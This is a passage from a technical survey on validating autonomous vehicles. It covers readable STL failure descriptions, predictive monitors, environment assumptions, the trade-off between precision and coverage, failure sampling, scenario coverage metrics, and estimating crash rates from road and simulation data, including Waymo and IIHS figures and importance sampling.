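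Trees can also repeat the same condition on several branches. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) recommends decision rules instead, which are separate "if these conditions hold, the test fails" statements. In its experiments, trees built with an earlier method's settings produced 40% more rules and 10% more conditions than this approach.

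Another option is to describe the kind of driver who causes the trouble. DeCastro, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties*, start with a learned model of other drivers. The model's parameters determine how the simulated drivers behave. An engineer specifies a behaviour in parametric STL, and the method finds clusters of parameter values that produce it. A tester can then fill a simulation with drivers who, for example, make the car behind them brake. Because the model was trained on examples, these drivers should behave more like people than a car whose every acceleration the tester controls. But a tester can interpret a cluster only by reading the formula attached to it.

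Recent work uses descriptions to guide the search for failures or to organize the failures it finds. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), an algorithm called DTFAL derives an "explanation" of where violations are likely and runs random simulations there. It found violations in 33 of 37 benchmark problems, which include adaptive cruise control and non-driving systems such as connected water tanks. *Dynasto* (2026) removes near-duplicate failures, turns each remaining trace into a sequence of events between the ego vehicle and its opponent, and groups similar sequences into failure modes. A sequence such as "cuts in, brakes, collides" is easy to read, but unlike an STL formula, it doesn't specify how close the vehicles were or how hard one braked. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* instead starts with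 an engineer's description of the danger, from which the software produces matching drives.

### Monitors that predict a violation

The descriptions so far can refer to anything in the simulator, including what another driver will do next, but a car on the road has only its sensors. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for STL formulas that predict violations from sensor readings.

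They tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car uses a camera to follow another car and must stay 5 to 15 metres behind it. A black box at the roadside can cause errors in the camera software. In the second, a car has to change lanes before it hits traffic cones. For each task, the team ran 2,000 drives for training and 400 for testing, and used the exact distances in the simulator to label each drive safe or unsafe. They then removed the last 100 simulation steps so that the formulas had to use earlier readings.

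Only 15% of the drives in the first task and 5% in the second were unsafe, so a learner that minimises total errors can do well by calling every drive safe. Two existing methods did that in the first task, and a third caught only 2 of the 69 unsafe test drives. Nesterini and colleagues prevent this by adding a large penalty whenever a formula misjudges more than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe drives. Their monitors caught an average of 53 of the 69, with about three false alarms. In the cone task, their best version caught 96% of unsafe drives, and 81% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was 93%, slightly below the 94% of a monitor that never raised an alarm, so accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose.

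Each monitor combines ten formulas, and training a monitor took 16 hours for the first task and just over an hour for the second. The best version adds up the ten robustness values and raises an alarm if the total is negative, so no single formula explains the alarm. Another version uses only the formula with the most extreme value, which gives the engineer one formula to read. This version worked equally well in the first task but less reliably in the second.

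The formulas are short, but they still need careful reading. One from the first task is:

◇[321,∞] □ (black pixels < 37.6)

The paper explains that after at least 321 steps, the number of black pixels in the image must stay below 38. But "eventually always" is a weaker condition, because on a finished recording it is true whenever the number is below 38 at the end, whatever happened earlier. The example from the cone task uses "always eventually", which on a finished recording also depends only on the last moment, so both formulas check only the last image despite their temporal operators.

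The experiment judged each drive once, 100 steps before it ended. On the road, the time of a crash isn't known in advance, so a monitor would have to check repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. Drives in the first task lasted 1,748 steps on average, long enough for many checks. Nesterini and colleagues also assume sensors without random noise, and they leave testing readability with outside users to future work.

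### Failure descriptions and learned driving rules

The search for failure descriptions uses the same kind of formulas as specification learning, and often the same algorithms. The main difference is that a learned driving rule, such as "keep a headway of at least 1.4 seconds", constrains the ego vehicle, while a failure description constrains the environment. Breaking the rule is a fault, and a drive that matches the failure description exposes one.

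Negating a failure description might be a shortcut to a condition for safe operation, which an engineer could put in a safety case. For example, if the car crashes whenever the oncoming car signals falsely, perhaps it is safe whenever the oncoming car does not signal falsely.

The shortcut is usually invalid. Every drive that matches a perfect failure description fails, but drives that don't match it may fail too. The description's negation is a *sound* condition, meaning that every drive that meets it is safe, only if the description matches every failure. The toy junction, with its two possible collisions, illustrates this.

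| Failure description | Is its negation sound? | Share of drives the negation excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The other car brakes hard at step 3. | No, the collision after moderate braking remains. | 0.10% |
| It brakes hard at step 3, or moderately at steps 3 and 4. | Yes | 0.11% |
| It does anything unusual in ten steps. | Yes | 22% |

The last description explains the causes of collisions poorly because most of the drives it matches are harmless. Its negation is still sound, but excludes many safe drives. Corso and Kochenderfer's score instead favours narrow formulas that match the most likely failures. For example, the negation of "the oncoming car toggles its signal in the first timestep" still allows the car to toggle its signal in the second.

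In their 2026 work on repairing rules, Gaaloul and colleagues avoid this mistake by keeping separate sets of rules for predicting passes and failures. If the condition in a failure rule is false, the result is "inconclusive" and not a pass.

### Finding a sound condition

An engineer who wants a condition for safe operation should search for it directly. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) calls such a condition an *environment assumption*, which means that every input that satisfies it must lead to an output that satisfies the requirement. The paper's algorithm labels a sample of inputs as good or bad and tries formulas in order of length until one separates the two groups well. It then searches for an input that satisfies the formula but causes a violation. If it finds one, it adds it to the bad examples and continues.

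One test used a system that misbehaves if a second signal drops below zero within 3 seconds of the first. The algorithm learned that the second signal must stay at or above zero for 5 seconds. This requirement excludes some harmless inputs, which is safer than allowing harmful ones. But the algorithm stops when its search for violations reaches its simulation limit, so the final formula is well tested but not proven correct.

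A proof can settle the question if the system is simple enough. In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) used genetic programming to generate a condition, then checked whether it was sound with a *model checker*, a program that examines all possible behaviours of a model. They tried 32 combinations of requirements and input types. Genetic programming produced a sound condition in 31, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search.

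The researchers found that conditions that exclude fewer safe inputs tend to be more complicated and harder to prove. In the car-following example from the previous section, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the gap must never drop below 2 metres. The condition "the initial gap is at least 30 metres and the front car brakes at no more than 7.8 m/s²" is sound and easy to read, but it rules out a 40-metre gap with braking at 9 m/s², which is also safe. For braking of 6 m/s² or more, the condition "gap + 200/braking ≥ 55.4" allows both cases, but few reviewers could say what it means.

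The same trade-off appeared in the team's industrial test, on the software that controls a satellite's orientation. Engineers had worked out a ten-term condition by hand. When the search favoured informative conditions, it found ones similar to the engineers' but could not prove them. Favouring provable conditions produced simpler ones in about six hours. The model checker could not load the satellite's complete model, so the team checked one component on its own.

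Even a proven condition applies only to the model and software version the engineers checked. If the simulator misses a real failure, a condition that looks sound in simulation is unsound on the road. If it produces a failure that wouldn't occur on the road, the condition excludes situations the car can handle. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) addresses the second problem by running each test in three simulators and treating a failure as a defect in the driving system only if it occurs in all three. This filter is sensible for failure descriptions but risky for a safety condition, because it would discard a real failure that only one simulator reproduces.

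Finally, a sound condition may be of no use to the car. The ego vehicle cannot stop other drivers from signalling falsely or tell in advance who will. "Safe as long as nobody signals falsely" accurately describes the software's limits, but no operator could guarantee that condition on a public road. The engineer has to turn the failure description into a rule for the ego vehicle, such as "when an oncoming car signals a turn, wait until it has slowed down before crossing its path". This rule needs testing too. Hard braking was one of the triggers in the third left-turn case, so an oncoming car that slows down briefly and then drives on might still cause a collision.

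## Balancing readability against coverage

In the left-turn experiment, 99.4% of the drives that matched "the oncoming car toggles its turn signal in the first timestep" ended in a collision. This figure doesn't show what share of the car's collisions happen that way. To judge a failure description φ, an engineer needs two measures:

- *Precision*, P(E | φ), is the share of matching drives that fail.
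- *Coverage*, P(φ | E), is the share of failures that match.

Both use the probability model of the environment, so a likely drive counts for more than an unlikely one. The toy junction, with its two possible collisions, gives these values:

| Description | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking at step 3 | 80% | 91% |
| Moderate braking at steps 3 and 4 | 82% | 9% |
| Either of these | 81% | 100% |
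| Anything unusual in ten steps | 0.4% | 100% |

Coverage equals precision × P(φ) / P_fail, so a precise description of a very rare event covers very little. The description "the oncoming car accelerates hard in the first two timesteps" had a precision of about 97%, but under the model this happens in one encounter in a million. If the car crashed in one encounter in 10,000 (an invented figure), the description would cover about 1% of the crashes. The pedestrian formulas that fixed accelerations at exact values have probability zero, so they cover no crashes.

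### Why the search favours narrow formulas

Corso and Kochenderfer's score is an average over the matching drives. An average can't exceed its largest value, so no formula can score higher than one that matches only the most likely failure. If a car had 1,000 equally likely failures, a formula that matched one of them would score as well as one that matched them all. In the toy junction, adding "and nothing else unusual happens" to "hard braking at step 3" raises the score from 0.00065 to 0.00080, although the longer formula matches no additional collisions.

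Corso and Kochenderfer list good coverage of the disturbances as future work. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025), which Kochenderfer co-authored, says that the earlier method generally fails to find a diverse set of failures. One remedy is to change the score, for example by searching for the highest coverage with a precision of at least 80%. In the toy junction, that search would choose "either of these".

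### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer simulates 10 million left turns drawn at random from the environment model, and 1,000 end in a collision. Because the draws are random, each collision represents an equal share of the failures. A targeted search finds some kinds of collision more easily than others, so the collisions it finds would not represent equal shares.

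Formula A, "the oncoming car signals a turn in the first half-second and then drives straight on", matches 400 of the 1,000 collisions. Formula B, "the oncoming car brakes hard and then speeds up again", matches 250. Fifty collisions match both, so together the two formulas cover 600, or 60%. Formula C needs five comparisons and matches 120 collisions, but 50 of these already match A or B, so it adds only 70 collisions, or 7 percentage points.

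| Set of formulas | Comparisons to read | Coverage | Points gained per extra comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40% | 20 |
| A, B | 4 | 60% | 10 |
| A, B, C | 9 | 67% | 1.4 |

An engineer who requires 5 points per comparison stops after B and reports that 40% of collisions remain unexplained. This rule saves reading time but ignores causes. Before leaving C out, the engineer should replay some of the 70 collisions that only C matches. If they share a fault that A and B don't reveal, repairing it could prevent up to 7% of the modelled collisions, which easily justifies the extra line. If C only combines conditions that happen to fit, the engineer should leave it out.

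The engineer should also measure C's gain on new collisions, because the search chose C for how well it fits the current ones. With only 100 collisions, a measured gain of 7 points would be compatible with a true gain of anywhere from 3 to 14.

Another way to raise coverage is to loosen A by giving the other car more time to signal.

| Time limit in A | Matching drives | Collisions among them | Precision | Coverage |
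|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 440 | 400 | 91% | 40% |
| 1 s | 1,000 | 550 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 s | 4,000 | 700 | 18% | 70% |

Loosening a formula never lowers its coverage, because every drive that matched before still matches. It lowers precision only if the newly matching drives fail less often than those that already matched. Here, extending the limit to 1 second adds 560 drives, of which 27% fail. If more than 91% of them had failed, precision would have risen too, and the original limit would have been too tight.

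### Sampling the whole failure distribution

Some methods give up on formulas and generate failures of every kind, in proportion to their likelihood. The main one is diffusion-based failure sampling, or DiFS, which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples, after which it can turn pure noise into new examples. In DiFS, the examples are disturbance sequences, and the network also receives a target robustness. The training works as follows:

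1. Draw sequences from the environment model, simulate them and train the network on the results.
2. Set a robustness threshold that the worst 50% of the drives fall below (30% for one system).
3. Generate new sequences with targets between this threshold and failure, and simulate them.
4. Lower the threshold, retrain on all the sequences below it, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

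The team tested DiFS on a two-dimensional toy problem, an inverted pendulum, a car at a junction, a lunar lander, and an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground. A disturbance sequence consists of 1,200 numbers for the F-16 and 96 for the junction, where they are errors in the other car's observed position and speed over 24 timesteps.

To judge the generated failures, the researchers first collected 1,000 true failures per system by random simulation. For the lander, this took two billion simulations and 520 days of computing. They drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, reaching as far as its fifth-nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. Density, which measures realism, is the average number of neighbourhoods each generated failure falls into, divided by five, and it can exceed 1. The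 third measure, the failure rate, corresponds to precision.

On the toy problem, DiFS reached a coverage of 0.84, a density of 1.00 and a failure rate of 0.90. More than 66% of its sequences caused failures even on the lander and the F-16, which fail in about one in 1.8 million and one in 9,000 random simulations, respectively. Adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which fits bell curves to the worst samples, both had coverage below 0.5 on the toy problem, the pendulum and the lander, and each tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly.

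Wang and colleagues extended the method to a junction where the cars can start from any position in a range. They made the sensor errors large enough to produce a measurable number of collisions, so the rates below don't apply to real cars.

| Direction of the other car | Collisions per million random drives | Failure rate of generated drives | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
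| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| East | 93 | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

These results are mixed. From the west, the model missed more than half of the neighbourhoods. From the north, after 90 hours of training, its drives failed only six times as often as random ones. The cross-entropy method achieved a higher failure rate there, 1.3%, but its coverage was only 0.48. Wang and colleagues explain that a model that generates many kinds of failure must include some that are harder to trigger. Neither method produces readable output, so precision and coverage can conflict even without a readability requirement.

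The coverage measure also needs a large set of true failures for comparison. Collecting them may be impossible for a car that rarely crashes. Engineers would then have to test the sampler on an easier problem and hope that the result also applies to the car.

A person can learn a lot from a plot of sampled failures. The pendulum's failures form two groups, falls to the left and falls to the right, and the number of samples in each shows how common it is. Wang and colleagues' plots show no dominant pattern in the collisions with cars from the south, which is useful to know before looking for a formula. But a plot doesn't give a condition for deciding whether a new drive belongs to a group, and nobody can work out a cause by reading 96 sensor errors.

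*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tries to make the samples easier to interpret. It applies DiFS and adaptive stress testing to commercial planners, then uses principal component analysis to find the patterns along which the disturbances vary most. These "eigenfailures" reproduce collisions in the same scenario and in similar ones. An engineer could plot such a pattern, but it would still lack a threshold. Averaging can also mislead, since a push that topples the pendulum to the left and one that topples it to the right average to no push. The paper lists preventing the samplers from repeating one kind of failure as future work.

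*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) gives the samples to a planner, which uses them to avoid collisions, so people do not need to interpret them.

Samples are most useful to a validator for measuring the coverage of readable formulas, as in the worked example. The accuracy of this measurement depends on the sampler. If the sampler misses regions that contain 20% of the failures, and the formulas match nothing there, a measured coverage of 60% corresponds to a true coverage of 48%.

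### Combining short descriptions with broad coverage

The simplest compromise is a set of short formulas. A *greedy* search chooses the formula that matches the most failures, sets those failures aside, and repeats on the rest. Its coverage is always at least 63% of the best possible with the same number of formulas from the same fixed list. The decision rules in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* are a set of this kind, with an average precision of 72% and an average recall (another name for coverage) of 88%. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on which test inputs the researchers generated, and would change if likely situations were given more weight.

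Engineers can also group the failures first and then describe each group. *Dynasto* reduced about 200 failures per driving system to about 12 patterns, and the researchers watched videos from the groups to describe them. They found, for example, that the ego vehicle changed lanes without enough space and failed to brake for a slowing car. The grouping algorithm puts every failure in some group, but a short description of a group may match only its most typical members. The engineer should therefore turn the description into a formula and measure its precision and coverage.

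In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), software sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of human drivers' crashes and near misses into named types, such as "rear end collisions". These names are easy to read, but a monitor can't evaluate them.

Choosing descriptions by the wrong measure can bring back the problem of narrow formulas. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) sorted real crashes of automated vehicles into four groups and generated 9,165 rules about which conditions occur together. It kept the ten rules per group with the highest *lift*, which measures how much more often the conditions occur together than they would by chance. Forty rules are few enough to read, but rare combinations of conditions can have high lift, so the rules may describe few of the crashes.

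A third approach leaves the choice between accuracy and simplicity to the reader. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, search for every *Pareto-optimal* description, meaning one where no other description does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Their example is a module that decides when an aircraft can trust its camera software while taxiing. The most accurate of three published descriptions scored 0.94 for accuracy and 0.71 for explainability, and the simplest scored 0.61 and 0.95. The third scored 0.90 and 0.89, so it was 0.04 lower on accuracy than the first but 0.18 higher on explainability. Under this description, the camera software can be trusted in the morning if the aircraft starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time of day if it starts within 0.5 metres.

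The explainability score depends on the description's size and on weights the user assigns to its variables, not on tests with readers. Size may be a poor substitute for such tests, since formula length did not significantly affect accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment.

The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Torfah and colleagues used 333 samples to claim, with 95% confidence, that each result was within 5 points of the best available. Their claim assumes that some description of the permitted size reproduces the module perfectly, which seems doubtful if the most accurate one scored 0.94. Without that assumption, their formula requires about 14,000 samples.

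Accuracy is also misleading here when failures are rare, as it was for the predictive monitors, because "no drive ever fails" would count as Pareto-optimal. A validator should measure precision, coverage and length separately.

### Coverage of scenarios and operating conditions

"Coverage" can also mean the situations that the tests include, whether or not the car fails in them. This is independent of the share of failures that the descriptions explain. A test suite might include every kind of weather while its failure descriptions explain only 10% of the collisions. Zeng and colleagues generated valid scenarios for 11 of 16 pre-crash types, which is coverage of this second kind.

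According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), statistical validation would still require far more scenarios than anyone can run, so researchers use simpler substitutes. One is *combinatorial coverage*, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in the tests.

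Suppose a tester varies the weather (dry, rain or fog), the light (day or night), the road (straight, bend or junction) and the other road user (car, cyclist or pedestrian). These options give 54 complete combinations but only 45 pairs of values, such as "rain and night". Each test contains six pairs, so six tests without any repeated pairs cover 36 of the 45, or 80%. Nine well-chosen tests cover all 45, but they contain only 36 of the 81 possible combinations of three values, or 44%.

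Some faults occur only when three conditions are combined. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) shows a neural network that detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were both white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. Testing small combinations can still find faults. *ComOpT* (2021) tested Apollo this way and found that the software could hit crossing pedestrians and fail to make simple right turns.

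Scenario databases need a different measure, because they contain recorded traffic. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sorted drone recordings of German motorways into 10 scenario categories, such as "cut-in", and attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "actor changing lane left". They count how many scenarios in each category have each tag, up to a chosen maximum n:

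coverage = sum of min(n, count) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

With n = 100, full coverage requires 100 × 18 × 10 = 18,000 examples. Nine of the 180 counts fall short of 100, by 612 in total, so coverage is 17,388 / 18,000, or 96.6%. With n = 10, coverage is 100% because the lowest count is 12. So coverage depends on how many examples the tester considers enough.

Coverage also depends on the categories. Only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any of the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise this to 100% without any new data. A category as vague as "driving on a motorway" would have the same effect.

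Simulators that generate scenes with neural networks don't always produce what the tester requests. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measures which conditions the tester requested, which ones appeared, and which ones appeared in a plausible drive that doesn't duplicate another. In its main experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced a complete result. The paper suggests stopping when recent drives add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure probability is precise enough. This is sensible, but new failures also become scarce when a simulator keeps generating similar scenes.

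None of these measures count situations outside the chosen vocabulary. The motorway recordings contain the paths of cars and trucks, so a mattress on the road has no tag, and leaving it out of the tests doesn't lower the score. Dividing a continuous quantity into ranges also hides cases. If "gap of 0 to 10 metres" is one value, a test at 5 metres counts as covering it, even if the car fails only at 9. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that the coverage of clustering also depends on whether the chosen features are complete.

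*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes tying coverage to specifications and hazards, for example by checking whether the tests reached known failure modes and the edges of verified safe behaviour. This makes the score more relevant to safety, but someone still has to think of the hazards. Measuring the coverage of failures helps here because it reveals simulated collisions that no formula matches. Someone can then watch these collisions and add the missing words to the vocabulary. This method still misses failures that the simulator can't produce.

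### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

Much of the conflict between readability and coverage comes from searching for a single formula and scoring it without considering coverage. In the worked example, adding B raised coverage from 40% to 60% without making A any harder to read. The published decision rules had 88% recall, which also suggests that readable descriptions can cover most failures in at least some systems.

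Readability and coverage will still conflict to some extent when the failures have no common pattern, as with the cars from the south in Wang and colleagues' junction. A few short formulas then can't match most failures without also matching many safe drives. Even then, better vocabulary may help. In the left-turn experiment, for example, a variable for the ego vehicle's margin might let one formula cover collisions that otherwise need several formulas about the other car's acceleration.

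Delecki and colleagues measured coverage but produced no readable descriptions, and Corso and Kochenderfer didn't measure the coverage of the descriptions they produced, so their results can't show how much of the trade-off between readability and coverage is unavoidable. An engineer could estimate this for a particular car by sampling failures, fitting increasingly large sets of formulas at a fixed minimum precision, and plotting coverage against total length. If coverage levels off at 60%, the engineer should check whether the unexplained failures share a feature that the grammar can't express before accepting that those failures need a longer description.

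## Estimating how often violations occur

To decide whether a car is safe enough, a validator needs to know its failure rate. Engineers can explain 60% of a car's collisions without knowing whether it collides once a day or once a century. The validator often has to estimate the rate from a record with very few failures or none.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. If the car passes all n trials, the validator can claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, because a higher p would give less than a 5% chance of that result.

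For example, 3,000 simulated left turns without a violation of the gap rule support a claim of at most one violation per 1,000 turns. The turns must be drawn at random from the environment model. A falsification search chooses its drives deliberately, so its failure-free drives cannot be counted toward n.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the bound to road testing. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

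The rate has changed little since. It was 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At 1.02, the requirement rises to 294 million miles, because safer human driving sets a stricter standard. Every death during the test raises it further:

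| Deaths during the test | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 617 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 760 million |

These limits come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier mileage estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are so few crashes.

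Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet has to record (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, for deaths at the 2013 rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Common events take far fewer miles to measure than rare ones, which is a practical argument for readable rules. If a car breaks its following-distance rule once every 1,000 miles, 96,000 miles are enough to estimate that rate to within 20%. This is a rate of violations, not deaths, so a validator who wants to infer deaths from it needs separate evidence of how often a violation leads to a crash.

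### Crash statistics from a driverless fleet

Kalra and Paddock considered it impossible to drive enough miles before releasing the cars to consumers. Waymo has since come close to their figure of 275 million miles, but while already carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

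The last figure implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it obtains the police report. The company doesn't list deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them.

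The most thorough independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to make operators' crash reports comparable with records of human drivers' crashes. Federal rules made operators report even trivial bumps, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the operators' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of 736 crashes.

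In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two Waymo crashes. The fleet had no fatal crashes in this period, but the zero-failure upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 2.2 in the same places.

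Both studies find a large reduction, but their human benchmarks do not always agree. Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes. Applying the same correction to the IIHS figures gives this comparison, in injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo's cars, by its own count | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
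| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

The benchmarks are nearly identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. This is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable if its cars do drive in harder places, but using the corrected IIHS rate instead would lower the reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco from 90% to 64%.

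Comparisons can also mislead when they mix crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing that count with the national crash rate will make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

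Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The share for driverless cars with someone on board was 44%, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes. This answers the concern well for the total number of crashes, but empty cars still lower the injury figures.

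Having a lower rate than the average driver may also be too easy a target. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes the worst drivers. Waymo has therefore also compared its software with a model of a driver who is sober and always attentive. The safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver, who would slow down near a school before any child appeared. Crash records can't provide either benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

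The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. Miller, who writes the Changing Lanes newsletter, disputes a claim by Impact NYC that Waymo has more serious and fatal crashes per mile than New York's for-hire cars. By Waymo's count, its rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles. For the claim to be true, the for-hire fleet's rate for serious injuries and deaths combined would have to be lower than that, but the national rate for deaths alone is 1.02. The claim therefore seems unlikely unless it relies on different data.

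None of these figures applies to other companies, since only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

### Software updates and dependent trials

Mileage arguments assume that the car stays the same over all the miles counted. Koopman (2025) objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 73 weeks to complete 294 million, and by then it would be running very different software.

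Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release alone has too few. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's past effect on road safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the next release, which could contain a new fault. Zhao and colleagues call it an open question whether every update needs regression testing (repeating old tests to check that nothing has got worse). A validator could count old miles towards the new version if it behaved the same way in a replay of them, but a replay cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

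The formula also assumes independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 left turns are 300 situations, each repeated ten times with tiny changes that never affect the result. The validator then has only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is one violation in 100 turns instead of one in 1,000. Road miles have the same problem, since all the cars in a fleet share their software. A thousand uneventful trips along one avenue provide little evidence about how the cars will handle a flooded underpass, and if the software misjudges the underpass, every car that reaches it may fail.

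### Why plain simulation is too slow

Simulation gives engineers a way to retest each release, but random drives rarely produce a failure. If n random drives contain k failures, the estimate of P_fail is k/n, with a relative standard error of

√((1 − P_fail) / (n × P_fail))

The relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. In the left-turn experiment, the model produces the two hard accelerations once in a million encounters, so observing them 100 times would take about 100 million runs. At one second per run, this would take more than three years on a single computer.

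### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbance trajectories from a *proposal distribution* q(x), in which dangerous behaviour is frequent, instead of from the traffic model p(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P_fail = sum of p(x) over x in E = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] over x in E

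The second sum is an average over drives drawn from q. A drive that fails contributes its weight, p(x)/q(x), and a drive that passes contributes zero. If a drive that ends in a collision is 500 times as likely under q as in real traffic, it contributes 1/500.

The best possible proposal is the failure distribution. Every drive from it fails, and every weight equals P_fail, so a single drive would give the answer. But to calculate those weights, the tester would already need to know P_fail. In practice, testers approximate the failure distribution from the failures they have found, which is risky if they have missed some.

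This can go badly wrong in the toy junction, where the true failure probability is 0.00089, nearly all of it from one hard braking at step 3. Suppose the tester's search found only the rarer collision, which follows moderate braking at steps 3 and 4. So the tester raises the probability of moderate braking from 0.01 to 0.5 at both steps, scales down the probabilities of the alternatives, and simulates 1,000 drives.

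About 206 of the 1,000 drives end in the known collision, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.25 = 0.0004. The estimate is 206 × 0.0004 / 1,000, or 0.000082, with a 95% interval from 0.000072 to 0.000092. The true value is eleven times higher, despite the narrow interval. The hard-braking collision is even rarer under this proposal than in traffic, and there is an 81% chance that it never appears in the 1,000 drives.

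If one such drive appears, it has a weight of 3.9, nearly 10,000 times that of the other collisions, and raises the estimate to 0.0040, more than four times too high. Importance sampling is correct on average over many repetitions, but here almost every individual repetition is far off. A single very large weight is a sign that the proposal neglects some kind of failure. When no such drive appears, the tester doesn't get this sign, and a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

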